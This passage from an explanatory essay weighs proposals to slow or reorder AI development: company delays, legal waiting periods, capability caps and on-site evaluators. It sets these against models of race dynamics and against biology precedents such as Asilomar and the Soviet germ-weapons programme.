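Under Gan's optimistic assumptions, six more weeks of safety research at the scenario's usual level would remove roughly 11 percent of the danger from later models. If a company put all its computing power into safety, six weeks would remove roughly 28 percent. Anthropic moved only some of its staff, so even if those assumptions are right, its delay probably achieved a reduction closer to 11 percent.

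Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the same news report. A company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Some safety work would be exempt, and a regulator could extend the period. A separate measure would impose a 14-day ban on using each newly trained model for research that makes AI more capable. He compared this ban to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

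A fixed wait has the most effect when progress is fastest. If a new generation of AI takes a year to build, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by about a sixth. If a generation takes a month, the same wait triples the cycle, so ten generations take about 30 months instead of 10. The wait would give people more time for testing when faster development left them little. It would also resemble Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable limit, because the regulator could extend it.

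Gan's results are less favourable to a related rule, under which companies could use only older models for AI research. The rule adds time late in the scenario, when the models are most dangerous. Its effect on the chance of catastrophe ranged from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall, depending on how safety research worked. But Gan tested a 21-month lag, far longer than Amodei's 60 to 90 days, so those figures may not apply to the shorter lag.

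Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI replied within hours, proposing a cap on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The cap would rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it could control the risks at one level before moving to the next. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by "perplexity", a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that companies calculate the score differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Perplexity is also only an indirect measure of how much damage a model could do.

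Amodei's plan went further on enforcement. It would let regulators ban dangerous releases and place independent evaluators inside companies, much as bank supervisors work alongside bank staff. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the use of on-site evaluators, because they could quickly confirm that a rival had stopped. OpenAI did not say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

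Without a law, an agreement between companies to slow down could be illegal, since competition authorities might treat it as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. Some critics think the companies mainly want rules that protect them from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks industries are less likely to capture their regulators when a subject gets so much public attention, because capture usually happens slowly and in private.

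Slowing down may also help the companies financially, since each new generation of models costs more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day it announced the delay, although the company had also joined a major stock index. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that common rules could help both firms and the public, so a proposal that serves the companies can still be a good one. But the companies' self-interest is a good reason for someone else to write the rules.

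### Two precedents from biology

Scientists have paused promising research before. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American researchers asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its likely danger. The American government issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

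This was close to an adjustable speed limit, and it worked under favourable conditions. The pause lasted seven months and covered only some experiments. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public grants. Genentech, the first big company in the field, was not founded until 1976, so a scientist who waited might lose a discovery to a rival but did not risk losing a trillion-dollar business.

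The Biological Weapons Convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, detection under the treaty was slow and trust was low. There were no inspections, and a weapons laboratory could pass for a vaccine factory. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

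An agreement on AI would be easier to check in one respect, because training a leading model takes huge data centres whose electricity use makes them hard for a country to hide. But inspectors would also need to know what the computers were doing, and Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes AI more capable. Companies and governments also have far more to gain from breaking an AI agreement than the biologists of 1974 had from ignoring Berg's request.

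### Changing the order instead of the speed

People can also choose which technologies arrive first. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. Freitas's proposal is an example, since it combines a moratorium on self-copying machines that forage with research on defences against them.

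This can be easier than a general slowdown because it need not give rivals an advantage. One of the rules Gan considers moves computing power from customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone, so new models arrive on the same dates as before. If the safety research achieves nothing, customers have lost some services, but the danger is no greater.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring kinds of research in which cutting corners brings little advantage, which their model represents as a larger m. With five hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, raising m from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues admit that the technology itself largely determines m, so researchers may have little room to choose.

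It can also be hard to tell which order of development is safer. Salamon and Shulman hoped that brain emulation could be a safer route to advanced AI. But Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that emulation research might first produce AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Such AI might be harder to understand than either a faithful emulation or an ordinary computer program.

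Safety research can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues developed a way to train AI using people's judgments of its behaviour, partly as a contribution to safety. OpenAI later used the method to turn language models into helpful assistants, including ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money into the race to develop AI.

By Gan's figures, a project that cuts later danger by 10 percent but makes advanced AI arrive a month sooner reduces the danger by only about 2 percent overall, because developers lose a month of other safety work. Protecting models from theft and repairing software before attackers can exploit it probably lose less of their benefit this way, since neither does much to make the next model more capable.
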